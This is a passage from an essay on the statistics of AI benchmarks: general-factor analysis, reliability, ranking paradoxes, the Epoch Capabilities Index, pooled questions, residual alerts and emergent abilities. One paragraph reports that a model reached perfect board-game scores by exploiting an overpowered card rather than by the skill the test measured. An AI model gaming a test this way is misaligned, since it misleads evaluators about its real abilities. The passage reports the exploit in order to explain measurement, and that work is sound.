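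Krakauer then subtracted the trend, so that each score showed only whether a model did better or worse than expected for its date. All ten pairs of benchmarks were still positively correlated, though the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71 and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. In people, that share is typically 40% to 60%. A model that does better than expected for its date on one of these tests tends to do so on the others, which is good evidence that the general factor reflects more than improvement over time. The adjustment may even be too strong, since part of what it removes is real improvement in general ability.

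The remaining correlations varied widely. GSM8K correlated at 0.90 with HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, but at 0.47 with GPQA Diamond. These figures are rough because they come from 19 models.

Krakauer also argues that models are becoming more specialised beneath the general factor, partly because the correlations between benchmarks are mostly negative, averaging −0.24, once the first component is removed. This is weak evidence because the five benchmarks had almost equal weights on that component, so each model's five residual scores must add up to roughly zero. That constraint alone pushes their average correlation towards −0.25, whether or not models have specialised.

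On a set of four benchmarks, the first principal component explained 92% of the variance in scores for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% for those released after September 2024. The later group has only four models, and they scored near the maximum on some of the tests, where small differences are mostly luck.

Missing scores are another reason, besides release dates, to distrust a tidy result. Most models have never taken most benchmarks, and PCA needs a full table. Burnham included models with as few as eight scores and filled in each gap from the five most similar models. This assumes that models with similar scores on the benchmarks they have taken would also score similarly on the rest, which is roughly what the analysis was meant to test. Filling the gaps this way probably makes the general component look a little cleaner.

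The benchmarks are also a selected set. Epoch AI tracks tests that have enough results, and developers try to score well on many of them. A hobbyist whose test ranks an old, weak model first will probably suspect a bug and may never post the test. All the correlations here come from a few dozen well-maintained benchmarks, so they are a poor guide to the 10,000 tasks on Kaggle. Few of those tasks have scores for enough models to calculate a correlation.

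### When a low correlation is only noise

If a new test correlates weakly with the general factor, its author may be tempted to announce a separate ability. But noise lowers correlations too, and small tests have plenty of noise. Spearman worked out how much in 1904:

r_observed = r_true · √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

A test's reliability is the share of the variance in its scores that comes from real differences between models. The rest comes from chance, such as which questions the author happened to write. Chance widens the spread of scores on each test but doesn't make the scores on two tests rise and fall together, so it weakens the correlation between them.

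For example, if two abilities correlate at 0.9 and the tests have reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the observed correlation will be 0.9 × √0.54, or about 0.66. That is slightly lower than the median correlation between Epoch AI's categories, even though the two abilities are nearly the same.

A test's reliability depends on how much the true scores of the tested models vary. The 7-point standard error of a 50-question test is an error variance of about 50. Among models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points (a variance of 225), the test's reliability is 225/275, or 0.82. Among a few top models with a standard deviation of 5 points, it is 25/75, or 0.33. The observed correlation with a good broad benchmark would then be only 0.49, even though the questions and the true correlation are the same. People who compare only the latest models are therefore especially likely to see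 small tests disagree with broad ones and to overinterpret the disagreement.

An author can estimate a test's reliability by splitting its questions randomly into two halves and correlating models' scores on the two halves. If that correlation is h, the reliability of the whole test is about 2h/(1 + h), so halves that correlate at 0.6 give 0.75. Spearman's formula then estimates the true correlation between two tests by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With few models, the estimate can exceed 1, which is impossible for a correlation and a sign that there is too little data.

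The formula also assumes that errors in the two tests' scores are unrelated. This assumption fails if both tests use a harness that happens to suit one company's models, or if questions from both leaked into the same training data. Shared errors like these raise the correlation, so a high correlation can also be misleading.

A real ability can be mistaken for noise. Ihle and Bynke, in their comparison of benchmarks to sensors, estimate a benchmark's noise from its residuals, the gaps between models' actual scores and the scores predicted from their general level. If some models really are better at spatial puzzles than their general level suggests, this method counts their advantage as noise. Testing the same models on new questions would help distinguish ability from noise, because an advantage due to luck shouldn't persist.

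### Claudiness

Burnham's second component is a small example of a pattern in the residuals. Its largest positive weights are on tests in which a model acts as an agent, including office work in a simulated company, two tests of operating a desktop computer, and building factories in the game Factorio. Its largest negative weights are on VideoMME (questions about videos), VPCT (predicting where a falling ball will land) and FrontierMath's hardest tier. Burnham at first took the component for something like skill at agentic tasks combined with weakness at vision and perhaps maths, but a colleague said the pattern described Claude.

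The five models that scored highest on this second component, which Burnham called "Claudiness", were all Anthropic's, from the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five lowest were all OpenAI's, and they included both GPT-5 and the far weaker GPT-4o-mini. Both can score low because the second component is uncorrelated with the first, so it reflects a model's style rather than its overall capability.

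This pattern could be a fluke, because the second component was only borderline significant when Burnham compared the components with those from random data of the same shape. Filling in missing scores might also have exaggerated the pattern, because the models most similar to a Claude model are often other Claude models, and copying scores within a family makes the family look more distinctive. But Anthropic was known to be concentrating on agentic coding, so an outsider would have guessed the same pattern. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and the same analysis might find something different now.

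### One deep ability, or many that developers pay for

Burnham gives two possible explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that one ability, which improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, many separate abilities each take their own work. They rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of them at once.

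Benchmark scores look much the same whether a general capability raises them all or developers improve each skill separately. If developers spend more every year on coding, maths and science, scores on all three will rise and correlate, even if work on one does nothing for the others. Controlling for release date wouldn't fully separate the two explanations, because a developer with a bigger budget than its rivals can score above the trend in all three.

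History has examples of each. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, was superhuman at Go and couldn't do anything else. A few years later, language models trained to predict the next word of ordinary web text were beating specialised programs at many language tasks. Burnham takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on agentic coding hadn't made its models exceptional at advanced maths. He thinks developers' heavy spending on training material for particular industries is stronger evidence, because it would be strange if general ability were enough. But that training might also improve the models broadly.

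Some research on leaked test questions also favours the contingent reading. When Spiesberger and colleagues gave a finished model a small amount of extra training on test questions, its gains mostly didn't carry over to related benchmarks. But this may not resemble what happens when a developer trains a new model from scratch.

The land-or-water maps better fit the view that narrow scores reflect general capability. The larger models drew better maps, though it's hard to believe that anybody had trained them to do it. Scores probably reflect a mixture of general capability and specific training, with training on one task helping less on other tasks the more they differ from it. These arguments apply only to ability, because misbehaviour needn't rise or fall with it.

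The value of small tests depends a lot on where current models fall in that mixture. In a deep world, a hobbyist's test is mostly another noisy measurement of what broad benchmarks already measure well. In a contingent world, a model's performance on a task depends on whether somebody bought training data for that task or one close to it. The wastewater engineer in Turkey then can't learn much from a high score on GPQA Diamond. Developers may not have bought any data on wastewater, so somebody has to test models on it directly.

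If developers have to pay for every ability, Burnham expects models to keep improving quite generally, but only while growth and investment cover the cost. Models would fall behind on tasks that nobody had thought to pay for, and broad benchmarks would be slow to reveal this because they mostly consist of tasks people already have in mind.

### Looking for an unusual enough test

To find out which world is closer to the real one, Burnham suggests checking whether an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual correlates with the general component. In a deep world, the correlation should be about as high as for any other equally reliable test. In a contingent world, models should rank in a different order or cluster at low scores.

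Outsiders don't know what developers have trained on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model. Also, the tests that attract the most attention are those on which top models do badly, and these are the most likely to make ability look uneven. A test that agreed perfectly with the general component would be just as informative but would attract less attention.

WeirdML, SimpleBench and Balrog come fairly close, and their weights fit the deep reading. But WeirdML tests machine-learning code, which isn't unusual for an AI company to train on, even if the data is odd. All three benchmarks were also in the table used to compute the component, so a little of their correlation with it is guaranteed. Epoch AI's index has the same problem. Its median correlation with the benchmarks it is made from is 0.90, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96, and Epoch AI says this is to be expected.

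*One Capability or Many?* avoids the circularity. It builds a general index from 421 model configurations, and when it tests how well the index predicts a benchmark, it leaves that benchmark out and estimates the factors again. Its thresholds were also fixed before the analysis. The paper focuses on benchmarks of economically valuable work. Tests of whether these benchmarks form a structure of their own conflicted with tests of whether they improve predictions. The paper also describes an earlier project, EconEvals, that wrote benchmarks for particular occupations. In most comparisons, the EconEvals benchmarks predicted scores on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, at least as well as generic benchmarks did, but the comparisons used only ten models.

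Epoch AI has since made several tests of the kind Burnham described. *Chess Puzzles* has 100 program-generated positions that appear nowhere else, though chess is familiar to language models. *Mystery Game Puzzles* uses the same method with a game whose name is secret. To prevent anyone from training for the test, Epoch AI hasn't published the prompt, any positions or the models' answers, so outsiders can't judge how unusual the game is.

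EBR-bench comes closest to running Burnham's test. Models repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, and Epoch AI plots each model's score against the score its general capability predicts, so readers can see which models do better or worse than expected. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), Epoch AI's launch report, focused instead on whether models learn from experience, and found little sign that they did.

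GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to an October 2026 update by Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen. Epoch AI has now banned the card. Before the ban, a chart would have shown the model far above its predicted score, and a reader could have mistaken that for a special talent at learning games. Spotting the card took some skill, but not quite the skill the test was meant to measure.

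EBR-bench, the chess puzzles and the mystery game are now also inputs to the index, along with 56 other benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's current list. With so many inputs, any single test adds little circularity. The shortage of models is a more serious problem. To have an 80% chance of telling a true correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.75, a tester would need results from nearly 50 models. Ideally, those models would all have been released within about a year of each other, because otherwise much of the correlation will reflect their release dates. Few people outside an organisation like Epoch AI could afford to run that many models on a test as long as a board game. A test of a hundred short questions would be much cheaper, and a hobbyist with an unusual subject could run one.

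## Ways of combining many small benchmarks

One small test gives a noisy result about one task. Someone with results from several hundred can combine them into a ranking, an index or a set of alarms. Every method discards some of the information in the scores, so the right one depends on what the person hopes to find.

### Averages and rankings

The simplest method is to average each model's scores across all the tests. The average is a fair summary if every model has been run on every test and a point means much the same on all of them. Collections of small tests rarely meet either condition. Vending-Bench reports dollars and WeirdML reports accuracy, so averaging them requires converting both to a common unit, and the choice of conversion determines how much each test counts. Even among percentages, a test on which models range from 10% to 90% affects the ranking much more than one on which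 they range from 70% to 75%. Missing scores are a worse problem, because a model that wasn't run on the hard tests gets an inflated average.

An organiser can also give some tests more weight than others. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes indexes for fields such as law and finance, with weights based on how often each capability comes up in the field's work. This is more sensible than weighting every test equally, but it can't account for capabilities that no test measures.

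Ranking models on each test avoids having to compare points across tests. Suppose model A scores 90, 50 and 50 on three tests, and model B scores 60, 55 and 55. A has the higher mean (63.3 against 56.7), but B wins two of the three tests. Using the mean is reasonable if points are comparable across tests, and counting wins is safer if they aren't. But counting wins treats a 5-point lead the same as a 30-point lead, and on a 50-question test a 5-point lead is well within the margin of error.

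Many leaderboards rank models by their mean win rate, which is the share of comparisons with other models, over all the tasks, that a model wins. A model's win rate therefore depends on which other models are on the leaderboard. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, give an example with nine tasks:

| Number of tasks | Order of the first three models | Order after D joins |
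|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

At first A and B each win 10 of their 18 comparisons, so they tie. Then D joins. B beats D on all nine tasks and A beats it on six, which gives B 19 wins and A 16. B is now ahead, although A and B compare exactly as they did before on every task. (A actually beats B on six of the nine.)

Ranking each pair of models by which one does better on most tasks would prevent this, but it doesn't always produce an overall ranking. On the same nine tasks, A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4, so no ranking of those three models fits all three results.

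The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every method of combining rankings has some flaw of this sort. Zhang and Hardt adapt the theorem to benchmarks by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. With at least three tasks and three models, no method that uses only rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- No single task decides every comparison.
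- If every task puts one model above another, the final ranking does too.
- The final order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two.

Win rates fail the last condition. An average of scores meets it, and the theorem doesn't apply to it because it uses the size of the gaps between models. But the result then depends again on the choice of units.

### Why varied tests give unstable rankings

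Zhang and Hardt measured how large this problem is in practice, which Arrow's theorem doesn't establish, using 18 existing benchmarks. Their measure of diversity is 0 if every task ranks the models identically and 1 if the rankings agree no more than random ones would. Their measure of instability is the most they could reorder the models by making changes that shouldn't matter. For benchmarks that average scores, they replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones, which shrinks the gaps between models on that task but should preserve their order. For benchmarks that use win rates, they added weaker models and checked whether the order of the top models changed.

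The more diverse benchmarks were less stable. The Open LLM Leaderboard, whose six tasks range from common sense to maths, had a diversity of 0.82, and the worst-case changes reversed the order of 54% of its pairs of models. SuperGLUE, a set of eight fairly similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.13, and the changes reversed only 12% of pairs.

These cases are extreme because the researchers could randomise up to about 99% of a task's answers, which nearly removes the task. When they had to leave at least half of each task's answers intact, they could reverse the order of 13% of model pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard, but one model still moved by 45% of the length of the ranking.

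Adding noise to a task has the same effect on the average as giving the task less weight, so the result means that when tests disagree, the final ranking depends heavily on largely arbitrary weights. This is a problem for ranking models by many small community benchmarks, because the main reason to collect them is that they might disagree with the familiar ones.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, look for cases in which the problem goes away. They used MMLU results that record measures such as accuracy, speed and output length for each of 57 subjects. When they ranked each pair of models by which one did better on most of three measures, they could find a circle like the one above in 51 subjects. Ranking by average position avoided circles but had the other flaw, that adding a model can change the order of the others. In one subject, adding Llama 2, which was less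 accurate than all 15 models already there, dropped Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth.

Majority voting works if the rankings are "single-peaked", meaning that the models can be arranged along a line so that, on each measure, one model ranks highest and ranks fall steadily in either direction from it. This held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and measures. An organiser can check the condition before publishing a ranking. Unusual tests probably meet it less often, because all the rankings must fit the same line.

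One advantage of win rates is that they are hard to rig. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated, for each of 4,507 models, how many of the 24 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard its developer would have to train on to bring it to the top. The median was 13 tasks if the leaderboard used average scores and 22 if it used win rates. With average scores, a huge lead on a few tasks can make up for weakness on the rest, whereas win rates give no extra credit for the size of a lead.

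The calculation assumes that training on a task always puts the model first on it. It also leaves out an easier way to take the lead, which B's developer could have used in the nine-task example by releasing D.

### One scale for models and benchmarks

Averages and win rates both work badly when most of the table is empty, as it is for small tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index handles gaps better. It uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a joint project of Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows

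score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. α is the benchmark's slope, or how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The formula is the psychometric one for a single question, applied to a whole benchmark, and σ is the same S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^−x). A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

The slope depends mostly on how widely a benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML and the puzzle test ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model has to gain about 35 points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

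The formula also gives each result a residual, which is the actual score minus the expected score. If α = 1 and C − D = 2, the expected score is σ(2), or 0.88, so a model that scores 0.60 has a residual of −0.28.

Two models can share a scale without taking the same test, as long as something links them. Suppose model P has taken only test X, model Q has taken only test Y, and model R has taken both. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose both slopes are 1.

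- On X, P scores 50% and R scores 73%. Since σ(1) is 0.73, R is 1 unit more capable than P.
- On Y, R scores 50% and Q scores 73%, so Q is 1 unit more capable than R.

Q is therefore 2 units above P. The method also gives estimates for the missing results, which are 88% for Q on X and 27% for P on Y. In practice nobody knows the slopes in advance, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores. This needs a lot of overlap between the sets of models tested on each benchmark. The original paper had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which left about four-fifths of the table empty.

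The index now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, including small tests such as WeirdML, SimpleBench and VPCT, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Before fitting the curve, Epoch AI rescales the scores so that random guessing scores 0. If it knows that some of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, it also sets the highest achievable score to 1. This correction can be large, since the first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of its problems outside the hardest tier. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

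### What one number gets wrong

A single capability predicts most scores fairly well. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, it explained an average of 81% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. Some of the prediction errors fit Burnham's "Claudiness". Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted at fixing software, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low index value even if it is excellent in its own field.

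The method is also vulnerable to duplicates. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves nearly doubles its weight without adding new information. An organiser can watch for this among a few dozen well-known benchmarks, but it would be a serious problem with thousands of community tests. People copy popular ideas, and fifty versions of the pelican drawing would have about fifty times the influence of one.

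It is hard to estimate the difficulty of a new benchmark that nearly every model fails. All the scores lie on the flat part of the curve, where a slightly hard benchmark and an extremely hard one produce similar scores. According to the paper, its method may overestimate the difficulty of such benchmarks. Many small benchmarks start out this way because their creators keep only the tasks that current models get wrong.

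Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the index. Another objection, made in the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, is that the distances between scores come from the choice of curve. The formula uses an S-curve, which makes the step from 50% to 73% on a benchmark exactly as large as the step from 73% to 88%. Other curves can fit the data just as well and would give different distances.

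The essay acknowledges that changing the curve would leave the broad picture much the same. Its greater concern is that people design new benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. If new tests start to cover a narrower range of ability, the index could show progress speeding up or slowing down when the models' pace hasn't changed. The formula can distinguish this from a real change in pace only if every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from its position and slope.

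The Rosetta Stone paper tested a method for detecting sudden progress. In simulations, the method usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none. The paper therefore recommends it only as a prompt for further investigation. On real data, the method found that progress became 1.95 times as fast in the spring of 2024, just short of the paper's threshold of 2. METR's time horizons sped up at about the same time, but the essay argues that this may not be independent confirmation, since the same habits of benchmark design could have affected both measures. The index is more reliable for judging which of two models is better than for judging how much better it is.

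### Four skills instead of one

People are a good test of the single scale because their strengths differ so much from those of models. Most people score almost perfectly on the puzzles in ARC-AGI and close to chance on the graduate science questions in GPQA, while many models do the opposite. The formula can't produce both results, because a person who beats a model on one benchmark must have the higher C, and should then beat the model on every other benchmark too.

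In 2026, researchers extended the index to give each test-taker four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄. Each benchmark has four positive weights, a₁ to a₄, for how much it depends on each ability, and a difficulty d. With g as the score that guessing would get, the expected score is

g + (1 − g) · σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

The researchers included human test-takers in nine tiers, from the average person to committees of experts. They named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depended on them most: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy QA" (mostly older question-answering tests). The four-ability version predicted scores that weren't used to fit it much better than a one-ability version did.

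Scores filled only 6% of the table of test-takers and benchmarks. The average test-taker had about six scores, which is few for estimating four abilities. Many different sets of abilities and weights fitted the data equally well, and repeating the calculation produced different sets of abilities. The researchers therefore had to assume strictly that a domain expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist at every ability, and that a committee is at least as good as one of its members. They also added a milder assumption that each new model in a family improves on the last, and by more if more time has passed.

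With both assumptions, all ten runs agreed on the four skills, but four runs placed the human tiers differently from the other six. Both groups fitted the scores equally well. In the group of six, the best models had probably passed the average person in fluid intelligence by the end of August 2026, but in the group of four they hadn't. Someone who saw only one run might have reported either result with confidence.

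The human lead on legacy QA is also doubtful, because nobody had tested models newer than mid-2024 on the benchmarks that best define that skill. People were ahead of the older models, but the newer models' positions depended mostly on the assumptions.

The assumption of steady improvement is reasonable for forecasting, but it can hide surprises. Strong evidence can override it, but a new model with only six scores may not provide enough, and a real decline in one skill would then look smaller than it was. More small tests would help if they covered many of the same models. A thousand new tests with three models each would leave a larger share of the table empty.

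### Pooling single questions

All of these methods use one score per benchmark, so they can't compare models on individual questions within a test. *ONEBench to Test Them All* (Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2024) instead merges the questions from several leaderboards into one pool and records how models did on each. A user types in a subject, such as "antibodies", and the software finds questions with a similar meaning, filters them by type if the user wants, and ranks the models on that selection. In effect, each user gets a new narrow benchmark made from parts of old ones.

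The questions are scored in different ways and were not all answered by the same models, so ONEBench reduces each question to a ranking of the models that tried it. It then combines the rankings with a method called Plackett–Luce, which gives every model a positive strength. The chance that a model comes first is its strength divided by the total strength of the models in the comparison. If three models have strengths of 3, 2 and 1, the first comes top half the time (3/6). The second then beats the third two times in three, so the chance of that exact order is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. ONEBench searches for the strengths that make the observed rankings most likely.

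On the Open LLM Leaderboard, this method ranked models in almost the same order as their average scores did, with a rank correlation of 0.99. On LMMs-Eval, a more mixed and incomplete set of image tasks, the correlation was 0.64. The order stayed stable even with 95% of the results deleted. These checks test whether the method can reproduce an average from little data, but they don't show that its ranking is better than the average.

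The researchers also deleted results at random, but gaps in community tests aren't random, because authors run the models they can afford and often stop once they find a striking failure. A model that people test mainly on questions it is likely to fail will look weaker than it is.

In ONEBench, Ghosh and colleagues selected questions on each of 40 narrow topics and compared how models ranked on each topic with how they ranked on the whole pool. They made the same comparison using random selections of the same size.

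| Questions selected | Rank correlation, random questions | Rank correlation, one topic |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

Models rank somewhat differently on particular subjects, but with only 100 questions, most of the disagreement comes from the small sample. Using 100 random questions already lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.78, and restricting them to one topic lowers it by only another 0.10. A user who asks for "antibodies" and switches to a surprising winner may be reacting mostly to noise.

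Pooling would suit community tests in some ways. Fifty questions from one hobbyist and thirty from another could make a decent test of a subject that neither covered well, and users could leave out questions that turned out to have wrong answers. But pooling requires authors to publish the result for every question, and many publish only a total. The search can also find only what is in the pool. Someone who searched a collection of standard exams for questions about wastewater safety would probably get chemistry questions and a ranking that looked reliable.

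Tests of misbehaviour don't belong in such a pool, or in the index, because both assume that a higher result is always better.

### How much twenty benchmarks are worth

If twenty benchmarks all show models improving at the same pace, it looks like strong evidence. Some critics suspect that it may amount to only about three data points, because the benchmarks share so many of their faults. The number of independent benchmarks that n similar ones are worth is

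effective n = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. The same reasoning lies behind Qiu's formula for near-copies of a question. When errors are independent, averaging n benchmarks divides the variance of the error by n. When they are correlated, part of the error is common to all the benchmarks and doesn't average out. With n = 20 and ρ = 0.3, the result is 20/6.7, or 3.

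| Correlation between errors | 20 benchmarks are worth | 1,000 are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.05 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

A set of correlated benchmarks is worth at most 1/ρ independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between them, so at ρ = 0.3 going from 20 benchmarks to 1,000 adds almost nothing. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports an extreme case in which language models rated the same answers ten times each. The ten ratings were worth between one and two independent ones. For the model whose ratings were least correlated, another ten would raise the figure only from 1.81 to 1.89.

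The ρ in this formula is the correlation between the benchmarks' errors. The correlation between their scores is much higher. Scores can correlate because the benchmarks all measure ability well, which does no harm. Errors correlate when something other than ability, such as a shared harness or LLM judge, pushes several scores in the same direction.

Nobody can measure ρ from the scores alone, so the 0.3 is only an illustration. If a fault raises a model's score on every benchmark, it raises the index just as higher capability would, and it doesn't show up in the residuals. To detect it, someone would have to compare the index with an outside measure, such as how well the models do at real jobs.

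Another way to count benchmarks is by how many different things they measure. *BenchScope* (2026) used results from 4,576 models to estimate that the six benchmarks in the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard measure about 1.7 different things. Removing MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, made almost no difference to the estimate. IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, added the most because its scores correlated least with those of the other benchmarks. The six benchmarks are therefore a poor way to find different abilities, though they may still be useful as repeated measurements of one.

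The formula offers some support for the long tail, because less accurate tests can still be worth having if their errors are largely unrelated. Suppose 20 professional benchmarks each have a typical error of 5 points and ρ = 0.3, while 20 hobby tests have errors twice as large but independent. The professional average will typically be off by 2.9 points (5/√3) and the hobby average by 2.2 (10/√20). But if the hobby tests' errors have a correlation of even 0.05, their average is off by 3.1 points, which is worse than the professional one. Complete independence is unlikely because hobbyists read the same forums, use the same few judges and prefer to post failures. An organiser could make the errors more independent by choosing tests with different formats, harnesses and markers, and by counting copies of the same idea once.

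### Alerts based on residuals

Even a perfect index would leave out much of what small tests might reveal, because it summarises what the benchmarks have in common, while an unusual ability or weakness shows up as a departure from that pattern. Epoch AI's present method, for example, estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark. A benchmark whose results often differ from the overall pattern gets a high noise level and has less influence on the index, even if it measures a real skill that the others don't.

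People looking for surprises should therefore use the index to work out what to expect, and then study the residuals. An alert for one small test could work like this:

1. Estimate each model's capability C from broad benchmarks, leaving out the small test.
2. Use the small test's results for earlier models to estimate its difficulty, slope and usual noise. Fix these values before the new model comes out, so that its result can't change them.
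3. Calculate the new model's expected score and its residual.
4. Divide the residual by the amount by which such results normally vary, and raise an alert if the answer is beyond a threshold chosen in advance, such as 3 in either direction.

The normal variation comes from the noise in the test and the uncertainty about the model's capability. If p is the expected score, s is the test's noise for a model that scores around 50%, and e is the standard error of C, then

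normal variation = √(4s²p(1 − p) + (αp(1 − p)e)²)

The first part is Epoch AI's formula for noise, which shrinks as scores approach 0 or 1. The second part converts uncertainty about capability into uncertainty about the score. In the earlier example, p was 0.88, α was 1 and the residual was −0.28. If s is 0.1 and e is 0.5, the normal variation is 0.083. The residual is 3.4 times that size, which triggers an alert. If the test is twice as noisy, the normal variation is 0.14 and the ratio falls to 2.0, so there is no alert.

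It also helps to compare a model's residual with those of its predecessors. If the developer's last three models had residuals of about −0.25 on this test, then −0.28 reflects a long-standing weakness. If their residuals were close to zero, the new model has probably lost some ability, or the test has stopped working properly. The size of the residual shows whether the model is unusual, but a change from earlier models is a better sign of a sudden gain or loss.

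Epoch AI already publishes something similar for groups of benchmarks. Its *Domain-specific ECI* keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index, but estimates a model's capability from its results in one field. A model that scores 160 in maths and 155 overall is better at maths than its general level suggests. These scores can show a one-off jump in one field, but not whether that field is improving faster than others, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same overall pace. The general index includes almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks and refit the statistical model. Until someone collected those results, a model unusually good at hacking would hardly have stood out.

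A large residual might come from a new skill, leaked questions, a broken harness or a trick like the overpowered card in Epoch AI's board game. To find the cause, somebody has to read the model's answers, rerun the test and, ideally, write new questions on the same subject. With thousands of tests, some large residuals will also occur by chance, so the threshold for an alert has to rise with the number of tests.

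The main practical obstacle is that most small tests lack the past results that the second step requires. If an author has run a test on only three models and two of them scored zero, nobody can reliably predict a fourth model's score. The test needs results from perhaps ten or more models, including several that score in the middle of its range, and then from each new model as it comes out. Few hobbyists will keep adding results, but a platform such as Kaggle could, starting with the tests that have the clearest marking and the least in common with one another.

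## Whether narrow tests catch gains in ability that broad scores miss

Alerts for small tests are worth setting up only if abilities sometimes appear suddenly without showing up in a broad average. The best-known evidence that this happens comes from BIG-bench, a crowd-written collection of over 200 tasks. In 2022, its average score rose smoothly as models got bigger, but on some tasks, models of several sizes scored no better than chance and the next size up scored far better.

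### The tasks that jumped

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion got 8%, and the version with 175 billion got 80%. Someone who had tested only the small versions would have concluded that GPT-3 couldn't add. The paper compares predicting a specific ability to predicting the weather on a particular day, which is harder than predicting a seasonal average.

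*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Two of the co-authors sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by how scores changed with model size. Scores jumped on 67 tasks and improved smoothly on 58, no model beat chance on 45, and the other 40 fit none of these groups. The jumps followed no clear pattern. They were fairly common on tasks involving analogies, but less common on arithmetic tasks than the researchers had expected.

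If scores on a third of small tasks really jump, that is a strong argument for having many such tasks. But some of these tasks had too few questions to measure a jump reliably. One, on logical arguments, had only 32, which gives a margin of error of about ±17 points for a score near 50%.

The model size at which scores on a task jumped also varied. PaLM, a Google model, beat chance on 14 tasks at 62 billion parameters, although two larger models from other families had failed them. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022) reports that a little more training of a different kind raised the largest PaLM's score on "navigate", one of the 45 flat tasks, from 55% to 67%, though its scores on a few other tasks fell. So a model that fails a task may be close to managing it.

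### How marking can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps came from the marking. Suppose the answer to a sum has ten digits, and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. If the marker accepts only a perfect answer, the model's accuracy is p¹⁰. In general, for an answer of L digits,

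accuracy ≈ p^L

| Chance of getting each digit right | All 5 digits right | All 10 digits right | Average wrong digits out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 60% | 8% | 0.6% | 4 |
| 70% | 17% | 3% | 3 |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 1 |

The model improves by the same amount in each row. Counting wrong digits shows that steady progress, but requiring a perfect ten-digit answer hides almost all of it until the last two rows. A small test exaggerates the effect, because a model with a true accuracy of 0.1% will score zero on about 90% of 100-question tests and appear unable to do the task.

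Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on four sizes of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same answers by counting errors instead of perfect answers, the jumps became smooth curves. When they kept the strict scoring but added more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also deliberately produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks, which nobody had thought of as having sudden abilities, by choosing a harsh enough measure.

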